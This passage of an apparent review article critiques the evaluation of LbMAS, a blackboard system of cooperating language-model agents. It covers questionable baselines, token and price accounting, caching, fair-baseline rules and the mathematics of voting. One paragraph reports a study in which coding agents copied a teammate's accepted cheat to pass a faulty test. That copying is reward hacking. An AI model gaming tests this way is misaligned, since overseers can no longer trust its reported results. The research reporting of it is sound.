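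Such differences in conditions can change scores even between experienced laboratories. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives Llama-3.1-70B 65.7 percent on MATH in the Qwen team's own test, 2.3 points below Meta's figure. On GSM8K, the Qwen team got 94.1 percent and Meta 95.1, and Han and Zhang's baseline of 94.84 falls between the two. Their GSM8K baselines therefore look sound, while their MATH baselines look somewhat low.

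Llama's score on GPQA-Diamond is much harder to explain. It is 12.7 points lower than Meta's, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors. If the true baseline is near 48 percent, the Llama team's gain falls from 15.2 points to 2.5. Using the Qwen team's score as the baseline reduces the mixed team's gain from 9.1 points to 5.0. One possible cause is the answer format. Han and Zhang required each answer inside a "boxed" marker so that a program could extract it. A single model that reasons at length and then omits the marker gets no credit, while a team has several agents and usually several rounds in which to post a usable answer. Han and Zhang do not report how often extraction failed, so this is a guess.

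The two baselines on GPQA-Diamond are doubtful, and the average gain depends mostly on that benchmark. Replacing the baselines with the developers' scores wherever those exist would put LbMAS slightly behind Qwen on average, but that comparison would be unfair because better prompts and more lenient scoring would probably raise its scores too.

### The missing vote over chains of thought

The results also include Major-Vote, for which Han and Zhang cite the sampling-and-voting method of Li and colleagues. Major-Vote looks like self-consistency, but its scores do not fit that method. It got 39.8 percent on GSM8K, where a single chain of thought got about 95 percent with either model. A vote over several chains could not plausibly fall to 40 percent when nearly every chain is right.

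The scores are close to those for direct answers instead:

| Method | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, Llama | 26.00 | 34.57 |
| Direct answers, Qwen | 40.20 | 42.83 |
| Major-Vote | 36.00 | 39.80 |
| Chain of thought, Llama | 62.20 | 94.84 |
| Chain of thought, Qwen | 76.40 | 94.46 |

On both benchmarks, Major-Vote scores between the two models' direct answers, so the voters almost certainly answered without writing out their reasoning. Voting can remove some random slips, but it cannot supply the intermediate steps that these problems need. The test therefore lacks a self-consistency baseline, in which a model votes over several chains of thought. Such a vote is the simplest alternative use of the many calls that LbMAS makes per question.

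*LAMaS* (2026) tested the small model gpt-4o-mini on GSM8K and averaged three runs. A plain prompt scored 87.5 percent, chain of thought 89.0 and self-consistency 89.9. The plain prompt did so well because the model still wrote about 280 tokens per question, enough to work through a school arithmetic problem. In Han and Zhang's test, by contrast, direct answers from much larger models were right at most 43 percent of the time, so their prompt presumably left no room for reasoning.

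Self-consistency gained only 0.9 points over one chain of thought in *LAMaS*, and its gain on the six benchmarks with Llama and Qwen is unknown. An average gain of only 1.6 points over Qwen's single chain of thought would have erased LbMAS's lead. Other studies compare teams with votes over full chains of thought, but LbMAS is not one of those teams.

### Later tests and newer models

As of early December 2026, no later study appears to have run LbMAS as a baseline. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) compares twelve existing team methods on benchmarks that include GSM8K and MATH, but LbMAS is not one of them. The paper's results do suggest that a lead of one or two points in one setup may not carry over to another. In Han and Zhang's test, MaAS scored 1.5 points higher than AFlow on MATH, but in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, AFlow led MaAS by 8 points, 37.4 percent to 29.4.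 Both scores are far lower than in Han and Zhang's test, which may reflect a weaker model or stricter conditions.

The closest thing to a retest comes from He and colleagues, who tested a blackboard team on all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. Four agents, all using the open model Qwen3.8-27B, first thought about each question alone, then could read one another's messages on the board before each submitted an answer and a confidence level. The most common answer won, and total confidence broke ties. This team got 90.9 percent right, and a team that debated for two rounds got 89.9 percent. Neither team was reliably better than one agent, although each team wrote about as many tokens as four agents working alone.

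This is evidence against a large benefit from a shared board on such questions, at least with a strong model, but it does not directly contradict the LbMAS result. He and colleagues used a board with no control unit, planner or critic, and no agent could delete messages from it. All of the agents used the same model, so they could not benefit from mixing models. That model was also far better at these questions than Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen-2.5-72B.

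Both models in Han and Zhang's test date from 2024, when single models were already scoring close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 96.7 percent on ARC-Challenge and 96.4 percent on GSM8K. Single models have since become much better at GPQA-Diamond, where Llama and Qwen got at most about half the questions right. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists Nemotron 3 Ultra, a newer open model, at 87.0 percent without tools.

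A team has little room to improve on a single model that already scores high. A model that gets 180 of the 198 questions right misses only 18, as many as LbMAS gained over Qwen. Without paired data, a team would have to solve about ten of those 18, and still get the other 180 right, before its gain exceeded two standard errors. Gains as small as those LbMAS showed on MMLU and ARC-Challenge would be undetectable.

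If the gain that Han and Zhang measured on GPQA-Diamond is real, it has therefore been shown only for models that often get those questions wrong. It may also hold for newer models on tasks they often get wrong, but these six benchmarks now contain few such tasks for strong models. Han and Zhang noted that LbMAS improved little on MMLU, which they called relatively easy, and recommended testing it on more types of tasks.

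## How to count the cost of a team and choose a fair baseline

On GPQA-Diamond, where LbMAS gained most over a single chain of thought, it used about 15,100 tokens per question, enough for many such chains. A fair baseline would give the single model the same budget as the team. But a team can use twice as many tokens as a single model and still cost less money, so the result may depend on whether researchers match tokens or money.

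### Measures of cost

Researchers use at least six measures:

- Total tokens are the prompt and completion tokens of all calls added together. A token read counts as much as a token written.
- Completion tokens leave out everything the agents read, which is often most of a team's total.
- Thinking tokens leave out both reading and the visible answer, so a limit on them equalizes reasoning alone.
- Dollars combine reading and writing at the provider's current prices.
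- Calls are easy to count, but one call may write five tokens and another five thousand.
- Elapsed time depends on which calls can run at the same time.

Token counts are most reliable when the team and the baseline use the same model, because different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Anthropic warns that its newer models may split text into up to 35 percent more tokens than its older ones.

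### The cost of re-reading a board

On a blackboard, agents read the same text many times. Suppose the question and instructions take q tokens, and agents post N messages of m tokens each, one after another. The first agent reads q tokens, the next reads q + m, the one after that q + 2m, and the last q + (N − 1)m. Together they read

Nq + mN(N − 1)/2

tokens but write only Nm.

With q = 200, m = 300 and N = 7, the agents read 1,400 + 6,300 = 7,700 tokens and write 2,100. Han and Zhang report similar averages for LbMAS on MATH, with 7,344 prompt tokens and 2,099 completion tokens per problem. The real system probably makes more than seven calls, but some produce very little text, such as those in which the control unit lists the next agents, and the cleaner shortens the board. The formula still explains how a team can read three and a half times as many tokens as it writes. With 14 messages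 instead of seven, the agents would write twice as much but read 30,100 tokens, almost four times as much.

### Prices for reading and writing

Providers charge more for writing than for reading, because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel but must write its reply one token at a time. They also charge less when a prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, because they can reuse the computation for that text from a cache. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), caching can cut the price of the repeated text by about 90 percent and the delay by up to 80 percent.

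The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google's price list.

| Model | Prompt | Cached prompt | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (until the end of 2026) | 0.75 | 0.075 | 3.75 |

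A completion token costs five times as much as a prompt token for all four models, and about eight times as much for Google's cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The price of cached text varies more, from a tenth of the prompt price down to a fortieth. Google bills thinking tokens at the completion price.

Because of these ratios, a team's spending can be divided very differently from its tokens. In *Tokenomics* (2026), Salim and Khatoonabadi measured the token use of ChatDev, a team of software agents, running on GPT-5 over 30 programming tasks. On average, prompts made up 53.9 percent of the tokens, visible output 24.4 percent and thinking 21.6 percent. If output and thinking tokens cost five times as much as prompt tokens, prompts account for only 19 percent of the bill, even without caching.

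The next table compares the seven-message board with a vote over six chains of thought at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. We assume that each chain has 200 prompt tokens and 500 completion tokens, and that the model writes 50 tokens per second.

| Measure | Board, seven messages | Vote over six chains |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 7 | 6 |
| Total tokens | 9,800 | 4,200 |
| Completion tokens | 2,100 | 3,000 |
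| Price without caching | 14.6 cents | 13.0 cents |
| Price with all repeated text cached | 10.6 cents | 12.2 cents |
| Writing time | 42 seconds | 10 seconds if all six run at once |

The board uses more than twice as many total tokens as the vote but fewer completion tokens. It costs more than the vote without caching and less with it. It is also slower, because each agent has to wait for the one before it.

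The row with caching is a best case, and it includes OpenAI's surcharge for storing new text. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), a test with three providers, found savings only above each provider's minimum prompt length, which a short board may not reach. The prompt would also have to put the board before each agent's role instructions, because any difference at the start prevents a match with the cached text. One model cannot use another's cache, so a team that mixes models, as LbMAS does with Llama and Qwen, would lose part of the discount.

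Discounts for slow service favor independent chains. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. All six chains can go into one batch, but agents that take turns on a board need a new batch for every turn. Anthropic also charges twice the normal price for a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast.

A study that reports cost only in dollars soon becomes hard to interpret because prices change. Google's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, will double on January 1, 2027. If a study reports uncached prompt tokens, cached prompt tokens and completion tokens separately, readers can work out the cost at any prices. *FlowPlan* (2026) notes that caching can lower the bill without reducing the number of tokens processed.

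### When deleting messages costs money

When the cleaner in LbMAS deletes a message, all the text after it moves up and no longer matches the cache, so that text costs full price in the next call.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a rule for when a deletion pays. Let c be the price of a cached token relative to an uncached one, B the number of tokens deleted, S the number of tokens after them and R the number of calls still to come. Each later call saves cB, and rebuilding the cache costs (1 − c)S once. The deletion saves money if

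RcB > (1 − c)S.

Suppose the board holds five messages of 300 tokens and the cleaner deletes the second, so that B = 300 and S = 900. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the deletion saves money only if more than 27 calls remain. At GPT-6.2 Astra's ratio of a twentieth, more than 57 must remain. An LbMAS run lasts about three rounds on average, so it would almost never have that many calls left. Without a cache discount, c = 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so the deletion starts saving money with the next call.

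The cleaner itself reads 1,700 tokens, the question and all five messages, to find the redundant message. Removing that message saves 300 tokens per call, so even a system without caching needs six more calls to recover those tokens.

Yang and colleagues measured how shortening the prompt affects cost in single coding agents, so their results apply to blackboards only by analogy. They replaced all but the ten latest command outputs with placeholders. This cut costs by 19 to 36 percent without a cache discount, but raised them by 38 to 116 percent when cached text cost a tenth of the normal price. Some agents also took more steps after losing information, so a shorter prompt did not always make the run cheaper.

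A board that only grows avoids the problem. Han and Zhang's variant in which the cleaner marks redundant messages could work this way if the program added the marks at the end of the board. They do not report the variant's token use, so we do not know how many tokens deletion saved.

Caching can also distort cost comparisons. Yang and colleagues ran several versions of an agent side by side on one server, and some versions got a discount for reusing text that others had already cached. Adding retrieved code to the prompt seemed to raise costs by 8 percent, but the increase was 36 percent once they excluded the discounts from text cached by other versions. A team and a baseline that answer the same questions on the same server could lower each other's measured costs in the same way.

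### What LbMAS and its rivals spent

Han and Zhang report token use for seven teams on MATH. The table gives tokens in millions, and a separate column lists the tokens that GPTSwarm, AFlow and MaAS used to search for a workflow. The "weighted total" counts each completion token five times to reflect current prices without caching.

| Team | Search | Prompt, answering | Completion, answering | Total | Weighted total | Accuracy (%) |
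|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPersona | 0 | 1.35 | 0.82 | 2.17 | 5.5 | 65.80 |
| LbMAS | 0 | 3.67 | 1.05 | 4.72 | 8.9 | 72.60 |
| GPTSwarm | 2.41 | 0.56 | 2.48 | 5.45 | 23.2 | 67.25 |
| ChatEval | 0 | 3.34 | 2.11 | 5.45 | 13.9 | 70.20 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 0 | 5.48 | 2.85 | 8.33 | 19.7 | 60.40 |
| MaAS | 6.85 | 3.77 | 2.39 | 13.01 | 33.4 | 70.77 |
| AFlow | 14.62 | 1.56 | 0.51 | 16.70 | 50.7 | 69.25 |

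LbMAS has the highest accuracy and the second-lowest token total. It used 13 percent fewer tokens than ChatEval but would cost 36 percent less once tokens are weighted by price, because a smaller share of its tokens are output. GPTSwarm and ChatEval have almost the same total, but GPTSwarm would cost two-thirds more because it produces many more output tokens.

LbMAS's published total is 4.72 million tokens, but its prompt and completion tokens for answering add up to 4.37 million, and it has no search stage that could account for the rest. The difference is about 640 prompt tokens and 70 completion tokens per problem. These may come from the call that creates the experts, but Han and Zhang do not explain them.

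AFlow has the highest total, but 14.6 of its 16.7 million tokens went into the search, which it does only once for a type of task. Answering took 2.08 million tokens, or about 4,150 per problem if it answered all 500. LbMAS used about 9,440. AFlow therefore saves about 5,290 tokens on each problem and makes up for its search after

14,621,000 / 5,290 ≈ 2,760 problems.

With completion tokens weighted by five, AFlow breaks even with LbMAS after about 4,860 problems. The break-even point may also be higher because AFlow probably answered fewer than 500 problems, as its score fits 277 correct out of 400. If its answering tokens cover only 400 problems, it breaks even after about 3,440 problems by the unweighted count. Whether AFlow is cheaper than LbMAS therefore depends on how often someone will use the workflow it found. AFlow would still be slightly less accurate, at least on these problems.

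### How many chains of thought the same tokens would buy

The cost table has no row for a single model. Han and Zhang do not report the length of their chains of thought either, so any comparison has to assume a length. The next table assumes a 200-token prompt for each chain and shows how many chains would use as many tokens as LbMAS did on an average MATH problem.

| Assumed length of a chain | Equal total tokens | Equal price (completion tokens weighted by five) | Equal completion tokens |
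|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 18.9 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| 500 tokens | 13.5 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 tokens | 7.9 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

If each chain is 500 tokens long, a fair baseline for LbMAS would be a vote over 13 chains to match its total tokens, six to match its price, or four to match its completion tokens. Han and Zhang compared LbMAS with a single chain, so the single model had a much smaller budget by all three measures, even if its chain was 1,000 tokens long.

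On MATH, Qwen beat all seven teams with one chain of thought. Its chains would have had to average more than 4,100 tokens to exceed the token use of MultiPersona, the team that used the fewest. That is very unlikely for school competition problems and a model of this kind. The all-Qwen version of LbMAS beat the single chain by 2.2 points, but Han and Zhang do not report that version's token use. If it used about as many tokens as the mixed team, it used about six or seven times as many as a single chain.

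### Why accuracy alone is not enough

A language model can often gain accuracy at extra cost by answering several times and voting, or by writing a longer chain of reasoning. Ranking systems by accuracy alone therefore favors those that make more calls, even if they are poorly designed. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) cites *AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor and colleagues, for the general principle that agent evaluations should control for cost.

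One way to compare systems is to plot accuracy against cost and discard any system if another is at least as good on both and better on at least one. Among the seven teams in the cost table, only MultiPersona and LbMAS remain. MultiPersona uses the fewest tokens, and LbMAS is more accurate than the other five while using fewer tokens. Adding Qwen with one chain of thought to the comparison eliminates both.

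Such a plot would be most informative with several points for the single model, such as votes over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chains. Readers could then see whether a team's point lies above or below the curve through them. A single chain's point at the far left does not show how high that curve would be at the team's cost.

### The PACE rules for a fair baseline

PACE, published in November 2026, turns this idea into a procedure. Researchers record six resources for both the team and the baseline: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. They separately log cached tokens, total model calls and any tokens used for search. Before looking at the results, they declare which resources they will match. They compare these one by one, because seconds and dollars can't be added together.

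For each resource, the report should state whether the researchers held it equal, matched it approximately, measured it without matching it, or left it out. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also sorts baselines into four categories:

| Category | Baseline | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A | One pass through a single model | Whether more samples or longer reasoning would do as well as the team |
| B | Two or more independent samples, usually with a vote, but no resource verified as equal | Whether the baseline had as large a budget |
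| C | A baseline with the same amount, or the same upper limit, of a declared resource | Whether the result holds for other resources or larger budgets |
| D | A curve of accuracy against cost over a range of budgets | Whether the systems differ in resources that the curve does not include |

The chain-of-thought results in Han and Zhang's study belong to category A. Their Major-Vote belongs to category B, though its voters apparently answered without reasoning. The study has no baseline in category C or D.

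A baseline may use any of the team's models and tools, but no call may read the output of a separate line of work. A single model may reread its own notes, and several models may vote. A simple vote might not work when the output is free text, such as an essay, so PACE recommends a baseline with one extra call that reads all the samples and chooses or combines them. Strictly, this makes the baseline a very small team, because the extra call reads the output of other calls.

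A team shows a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource. A baseline that did at least as well as the team, using no more of any declared resource, is enough to rule out a gain.

Suppose a team uses 9,800 tokens per question and scores 73 percent. If a vote over five chains from a single model scores 74 with 3,500 tokens, the team has no advantage at its budget, because the single model scores higher with fewer tokens. If that vote scores 72 instead, the result is inconclusive, because a larger vote might reach 74. If a vote over 14 chains uses 9,800 tokens and scores 72, the team has beaten that vote. Even then, another way of using the single model, such as one long chain, might beat the team.

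Under this rule, the mixed version of LbMAS fares differently on MATH and GPQA-Diamond. On MATH, Qwen with a single chain of thought scored higher than LbMAS and almost certainly used fewer tokens. This is evidence against a gain from LbMAS, though the difference could be due to chance. On GPQA-Diamond, LbMAS scored higher but probably used many times as many tokens, so even if the difference is real, we can't tell whether LbMAS would still score higher if both used a similar number of tokens.

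Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also splits a team's lead over a single pass into two parts. In the invented example from the beginning, a debate scored 80 percent, one chain of thought 75 and a vote with the debate's resources 82. If that vote is the best that independent work can do at this budget, the lead is

80 − 75 = (82 − 75) + (80 − 82) = 7 − 2.

The larger budget adds seven points, and communication subtracts two. The true loss from communication could be larger, because a vote gives only a lower bound on the best possible score without communication, which nobody knows in practice.

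If all agents in a team answer alone before they read anything, researchers can use a vote over those first answers as a baseline without making extra calls. The vote uses fewer tokens than the full run, so a team that doesn't beat it shows no gain at comparable cost. The blackboard team that He and colleagues tested on GPQA-Diamond allows this comparison. In LbMAS, each agent reads what earlier ones have posted even in the first round, so testing it would require separate runs of the single model.

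### How many samples equal one debate

To credit a team with a gain, researchers need to know how many independent samples would use as many tokens. PACE provides a formula for a debate with K agents and T rounds. Let p be the number of prompt tokens in one sample and ℓ the number of completion tokens, so that one sample costs p + ℓ. The debate makes KT calls, which cost KT(p + ℓ) before any agent reads another's work. In every round after the first, each of the K agents also reads K − 1 messages of ℓ tokens, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ. Dividing the sum by the cost of one sample gives

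k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ/(p + ℓ).

Here r is the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, as when a model reads 800 tokens and writes 200, the formula gives

k = 15 + 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.2 = 23.

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, a debate among five agents used as many tokens as about 22 samples. A vote over five samples, one for each agent, would therefore use less than a quarter of the debate's tokens.

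A blackboard team needs a larger baseline because its agents read more than the last round's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a second formula for agents that read everything from earlier rounds. Dividing the cost of reading and writing N messages by the cost of one sample gives a third formula, for agents that write one at a time and read the whole board, as in LbMAS. The table compares the formulas for 15 messages and r = 0.2.

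| What each agent reads | Equivalent number of samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The other agents' messages from the last round | KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r | 23 |
| All messages from earlier rounds | KT + K²T(T − 1)r/2 | 30 |
| All messages so far, including those from the current round | N + N(N − 1)r/2 | 36 |

The result depends strongly on r. For short questions with long answers, such as 200 tokens read and 500 written, r is about 0.71, and the same five-agent debate equals about 44 samples. The number of equivalent samples falls again when agents think at length but share only a brief answer, because the other agents then have little to read.

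These sample counts match the debate only in total tokens. If completion tokens cost five times as much as prompt tokens, the example with 800 tokens read and 200 written needs about 19 samples, rather than 23, to match the debate's price. Caching would lower that number further, since much of a debate's extra cost comes from repeated reading. A team could therefore beat a vote that has the same price but lose to one that uses the same total tokens.

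## Why reading other agents' work can raise or lower accuracy

On MATH, LbMAS used more than three quarters of its tokens for reading. Those tokens could have been used to generate more independent answers to vote on, so a blackboard team is more accurate for the same number of tokens only if reading one another's work improves accuracy more than the extra answers would. Reading can help an agent correct a mistake or lead it to copy one.

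### The case for a shared record

Han and Zhang expect LbMAS to work because agents exchange more information through a shared board than they do in other teams, and because the control unit can pick agents that suit the messages already on the board. Language models sometimes state invented facts with confidence. The critic can read such claims on the board, and Han and Zhang expect its objections to make the responsible agents reconsider.

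Reading other agents' work should help most when an answer is easier to check than to find. A model may have to try many divisions to find the prime factors of 8,633, but once another agent posts 89 × 97, a single multiplication confirms it. For many exam questions, checking an answer is no easier than finding it. A model that doesn't know which enzyme a question describes may be no better at judging another agent's answer.

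*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) provides direct evidence that agents catch one another's errors. It reports more than 5,500 debates and control runs with 23 small open models. Counting every agent on every problem, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 percent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0 percent. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams that mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 percent when agents first read one another's answers, then stayed flat through the fifth round.

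A shared record should also stop information from getting lost between agents, because a summary passed from one agent to the next may leave out a detail that matters later. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) cites a taxonomy of team failures by Cemri and colleagues, which helps explain how coordination can cause drift and loss of information. The taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. A board could reduce misalignment because every agent can read the original message instead of a summary, but it does not fix badly written roles or check results by itself.

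### What messages can add

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect less from teams. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can read, including its own earlier reasoning, and M the messages that a team computes from C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures, in bits, how much knowing C reduces the uncertainty about Y. Because M depends on Y only through C, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

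I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Let Pₑ(C) be the lowest error rate that any reader of C could achieve, and Pₑ(M) the lowest for a reader of M alone. Then

Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).

An ideal reader of the full context C does at least as well as an ideal reader of the team's messages, because anyone who has C can produce the same messages the team would have produced and then interpret them in the best possible way. For example, suppose a question has four equally likely answers and the context singles out one, which takes two bits of information. A message that only narrows the choice to two answers carries one bit, and its best reader is wrong half the time.

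However, agents on a blackboard usually see the question as well as the messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a result that fits this case better. Let S be the material that every agent receives, X₁ to X_K the evidence that only one agent each receives, and H the full record of their messages. Then

if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0.

If the agents' private evidence adds nothing to what they all know, conversation between them can't add anything either. When every agent gets the same exam question, the theory therefore predicts that reading the board would neither raise nor lower an ideal reader's accuracy.

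Unlike an ideal reader, a real model has limited computation, so a message can help it without adding information in this sense. The number 8,633 fully determines its factors, but a message that 89 is one of them saves the next agent nearly all the work of finding them. Similarly, a written chain of thought adds no information about a problem, yet it made Llama far more accurate on GSM8K. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore notes that the result does not rank debate against self-consistency when both use the same number of tokens. Both spend extra computation on the same question, and only experiments can show which is better.

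Real models may also overlook a fact in a long prompt because of its position, or be distracted by irrelevant text. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version, C̃. The inequality still guarantees that I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), but not that I(Y; C̃) ≥ I(Y; M). A team that filters the material well may therefore beat a single model that reads all of it badly. Tran and Kiela predict that a single agent does best when the context is clean and that its lead shrinks as the context gets worse. They tested this prediction with equal budgets of thinking tokens.

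A few good notes on a blackboard could shorten what later agents need to read, but a board full of redundant or wrong messages is itself a long, noisy context. In the worst case, the record leaves no room for an answer. Ferreira and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B scored 82 percent in one set of GPQA debates with room for 131,000 tokens, but only 24 percent with room for 16,000, because the growing transcript crowded out the final answers.

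### Evidence that is useful only when combined

The prediction of a tie no longer holds when agents have different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with the exclusive-or function, written ⊕. Suppose three agents each see the result of one fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and the correct answer is

Y = X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ X₃,

which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. An agent that sees only its own toss knows nothing about the answer. Two tosses don't help either, because the third still decides between odd and even. All three together settle it.

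These agents are right half the time if they vote without communicating, however many answers each one gives, but they can be right every time if they post their tosses on a board. No agent could tell from its own toss that it was worth posting, and a control unit that evaluated each message separately would reject all three as useless.

### When a round of reading lowers accuracy

Even when messages add no information, they can change answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models one round of communication with two probabilities: a, the chance that a wrong agent becomes right, and b, the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If a proportion p of agents are right before the round, the proportion afterwards is

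p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

The round raises accuracy if (1 − p)a is greater than pb, which is the case when p is below the threshold

p* = a/(a + b).

Suppose that in each round of reading, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a = 0.3, and an agent with the right answer abandons it with probability b = 0.1. Average accuracy then falls if it starts above a threshold of a/(a + b) = 0.75 and rises if it starts below. If 85 of 100 agents start with the right answer, on average 8.5 of them lose it and 4.5 of the other 15 find it, so accuracy falls to 81 percent. If only 60 start with the right answer, on average 6 lose it and 12 find it, so accuracy rises to 66 percent. Each round multiplies the distance from the threshold by 1 − a − b, which is 0.6 here.

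| Accuracy before communication | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.0% | 69.6% | 71.8% | 75% |
| 70% | 72.0% | 73.2% | 73.9% | 75% |
| 85% | 81.0% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 75% |

In this example, a wrong agent is three times as likely to switch to a right answer as a right agent is to switch to a wrong one. Communication still lowers the strongest group's accuracy, because that group has few wrong answers to correct. A team could therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. LbMAS did not show this pattern in mathematics. With only Llama agents, it lost accuracy on both MATH and the easier GSM8K, and with only Qwen agents, it gained on both. The two models may have different values of a and b.

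We can put the changes that Ferreira and colleagues counted into the formula. If 80 percent of the first answers were right, a would be 0.076/0.20 = 0.38, b would be 0.040/0.80 = 0.05, and the threshold would be about 0.88. Whatever the true starting accuracy was, it was below the threshold, because agents made more helpful changes than harmful ones.

An agent can change its answer without being influenced by another agent's message. Suppose agents ignore the board and answer again, with an 80 percent chance of being right each time, regardless of their first answer. They will correct 80 percent of their wrong answers and abandon 20 percent of their right ones. Overall, 32 percent of answers will switch between right and wrong, but accuracy will stay at 80 percent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore calls for a control run without communication before anyone attributes the changes to persuasion.

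The formula also assumes that a and b are constant. In a real team, an agent is probably more likely to abandon its answer when four others disagree with it than when one does. The formula shows how communication can lower accuracy, but with fixed values of a and b it can't predict what a particular team will do.

### Why votes need independent errors

The threshold describes the average agent, but a team has to give one answer. Three independent voters who are each right 70 percent of the time have a right majority with probability

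3(0.7)²(0.3) + (0.7)³ = 0.784.

The vote is more accurate than each voter because the voters make mistakes on different questions. If the other two voters copy the first, each is still right 70 percent of the time, but the vote is also right only 70 percent of the time, so the 8.4-point gain disappears.

Communication can make every agent more accurate and still make the team less accurate. Suppose three agents are each right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors, and a majority vote decides the team's answer. Before they communicate, the vote is right 78.4 percent of the time. If each round of reading corrects 30 percent of wrong answers and turns 10 percent of right answers wrong, one round raises each agent's accuracy to 72 percent. But if the agents also come to agree on every question, their vote is right only 72 percent of the time. More rounds at the same rates can't close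 the gap, because individual accuracy never exceeds 75 percent.

A vote fails when most voters share the same wrong answer, but discussion can sometimes correct it. In debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran, teams of different models overturned 63.7 percent of wrong first-round majorities, and teams that used a single model overturned 42.9 percent. Discussion can also overturn correct majorities, and whether it beats a vote depends on how many it overturns.

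Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a standard formula to express how much correlated errors cost. If K agents' errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them reduces random variation only as much as averaging

K_eff = K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent agents would. Five agents count as 5 when ρ = 0, as 2.5 when ρ = 0.25, and as about 1.7 when ρ = 0.5. This is a guide to the value of a vote and not its exact accuracy.

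Answers from one model are correlated, since they share that model's misconceptions. If the correlation is ρ, any number of answers counts as at most 1/ρ independent voters, so at a correlation of 0.5, 22 samples count as only 1.9. This limit gives teams an opportunity, because a large vote eventually stops improving. But reading one another's answers tends to raise the correlation further. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if agents only imitate one another, a vote among them approaches the accuracy of a single answer. In his experiment, debate ended in unanimous errors more often than independent sampling did.

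On many blackboards, agents' answers are correlated from the first message onward. In LbMAS, for example, agents take turns, so the team never has a set of independent answers to vote on. ArcticSwarm's results suggest that this lack of independence matters, since its teams kept a wrong first candidate more often when every agent could read the board.

Agents can copy misconduct as well as mistakes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a rule. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94 percent broke the rule, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Some agents also copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected, but one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat.

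### Mixing different models

Using different models is one way to make agents' errors less alike. Han and Zhang mixed Llama and Qwen because earlier work had found that teams that combined different models did better than teams that used only one, since each model could make up for the others' limitations.

Mixing has a cost when the models are not equally good. Suppose one model is right 80 percent of the time, two others are right 60 percent of the time, and all their errors are independent. Their majority is right with probability

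0.8 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.744,

so the strong model does better alone. If the two weaker models are right 70 percent of the time, the result is 0.826 and mixing helps. Llama's weakness in mathematics may likewise explain why the mixed version of LbMAS did worse than the all-Qwen version on MATH.

There is more evidence on another design, Mixture-of-Agents, in which several models (the proposers) answer separately and one more (the aggregator) reads all the answers and writes a final one. The proposers do not read one another's work, so the results apply to blackboards only by analogy. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reports that using several different models consistently gave better results.

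*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion by comparing a mixture of answers from six different models with six answers from the best of them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers a system's answers to GPT-4's, the mixture scored 59.1 percent and the six answers from one model scored 65.7 percent. Individually, the six models scored between 25.4 and 53.1 percent, so the mixture included several much weaker models.

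They then used MMLU, MATH and CRUX, a benchmark on what short Python functions do, to test three small models with different strengths. Every combination used six proposers and the same aggregator. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Best model, one answer | Best of 13 mixtures | Six answers from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.16 | 68.90 | 69.01 |
| CRUX | 49.51 | 47.00 | 50.75 |
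| MATH | 69.57 | 67.62 | 68.42 |

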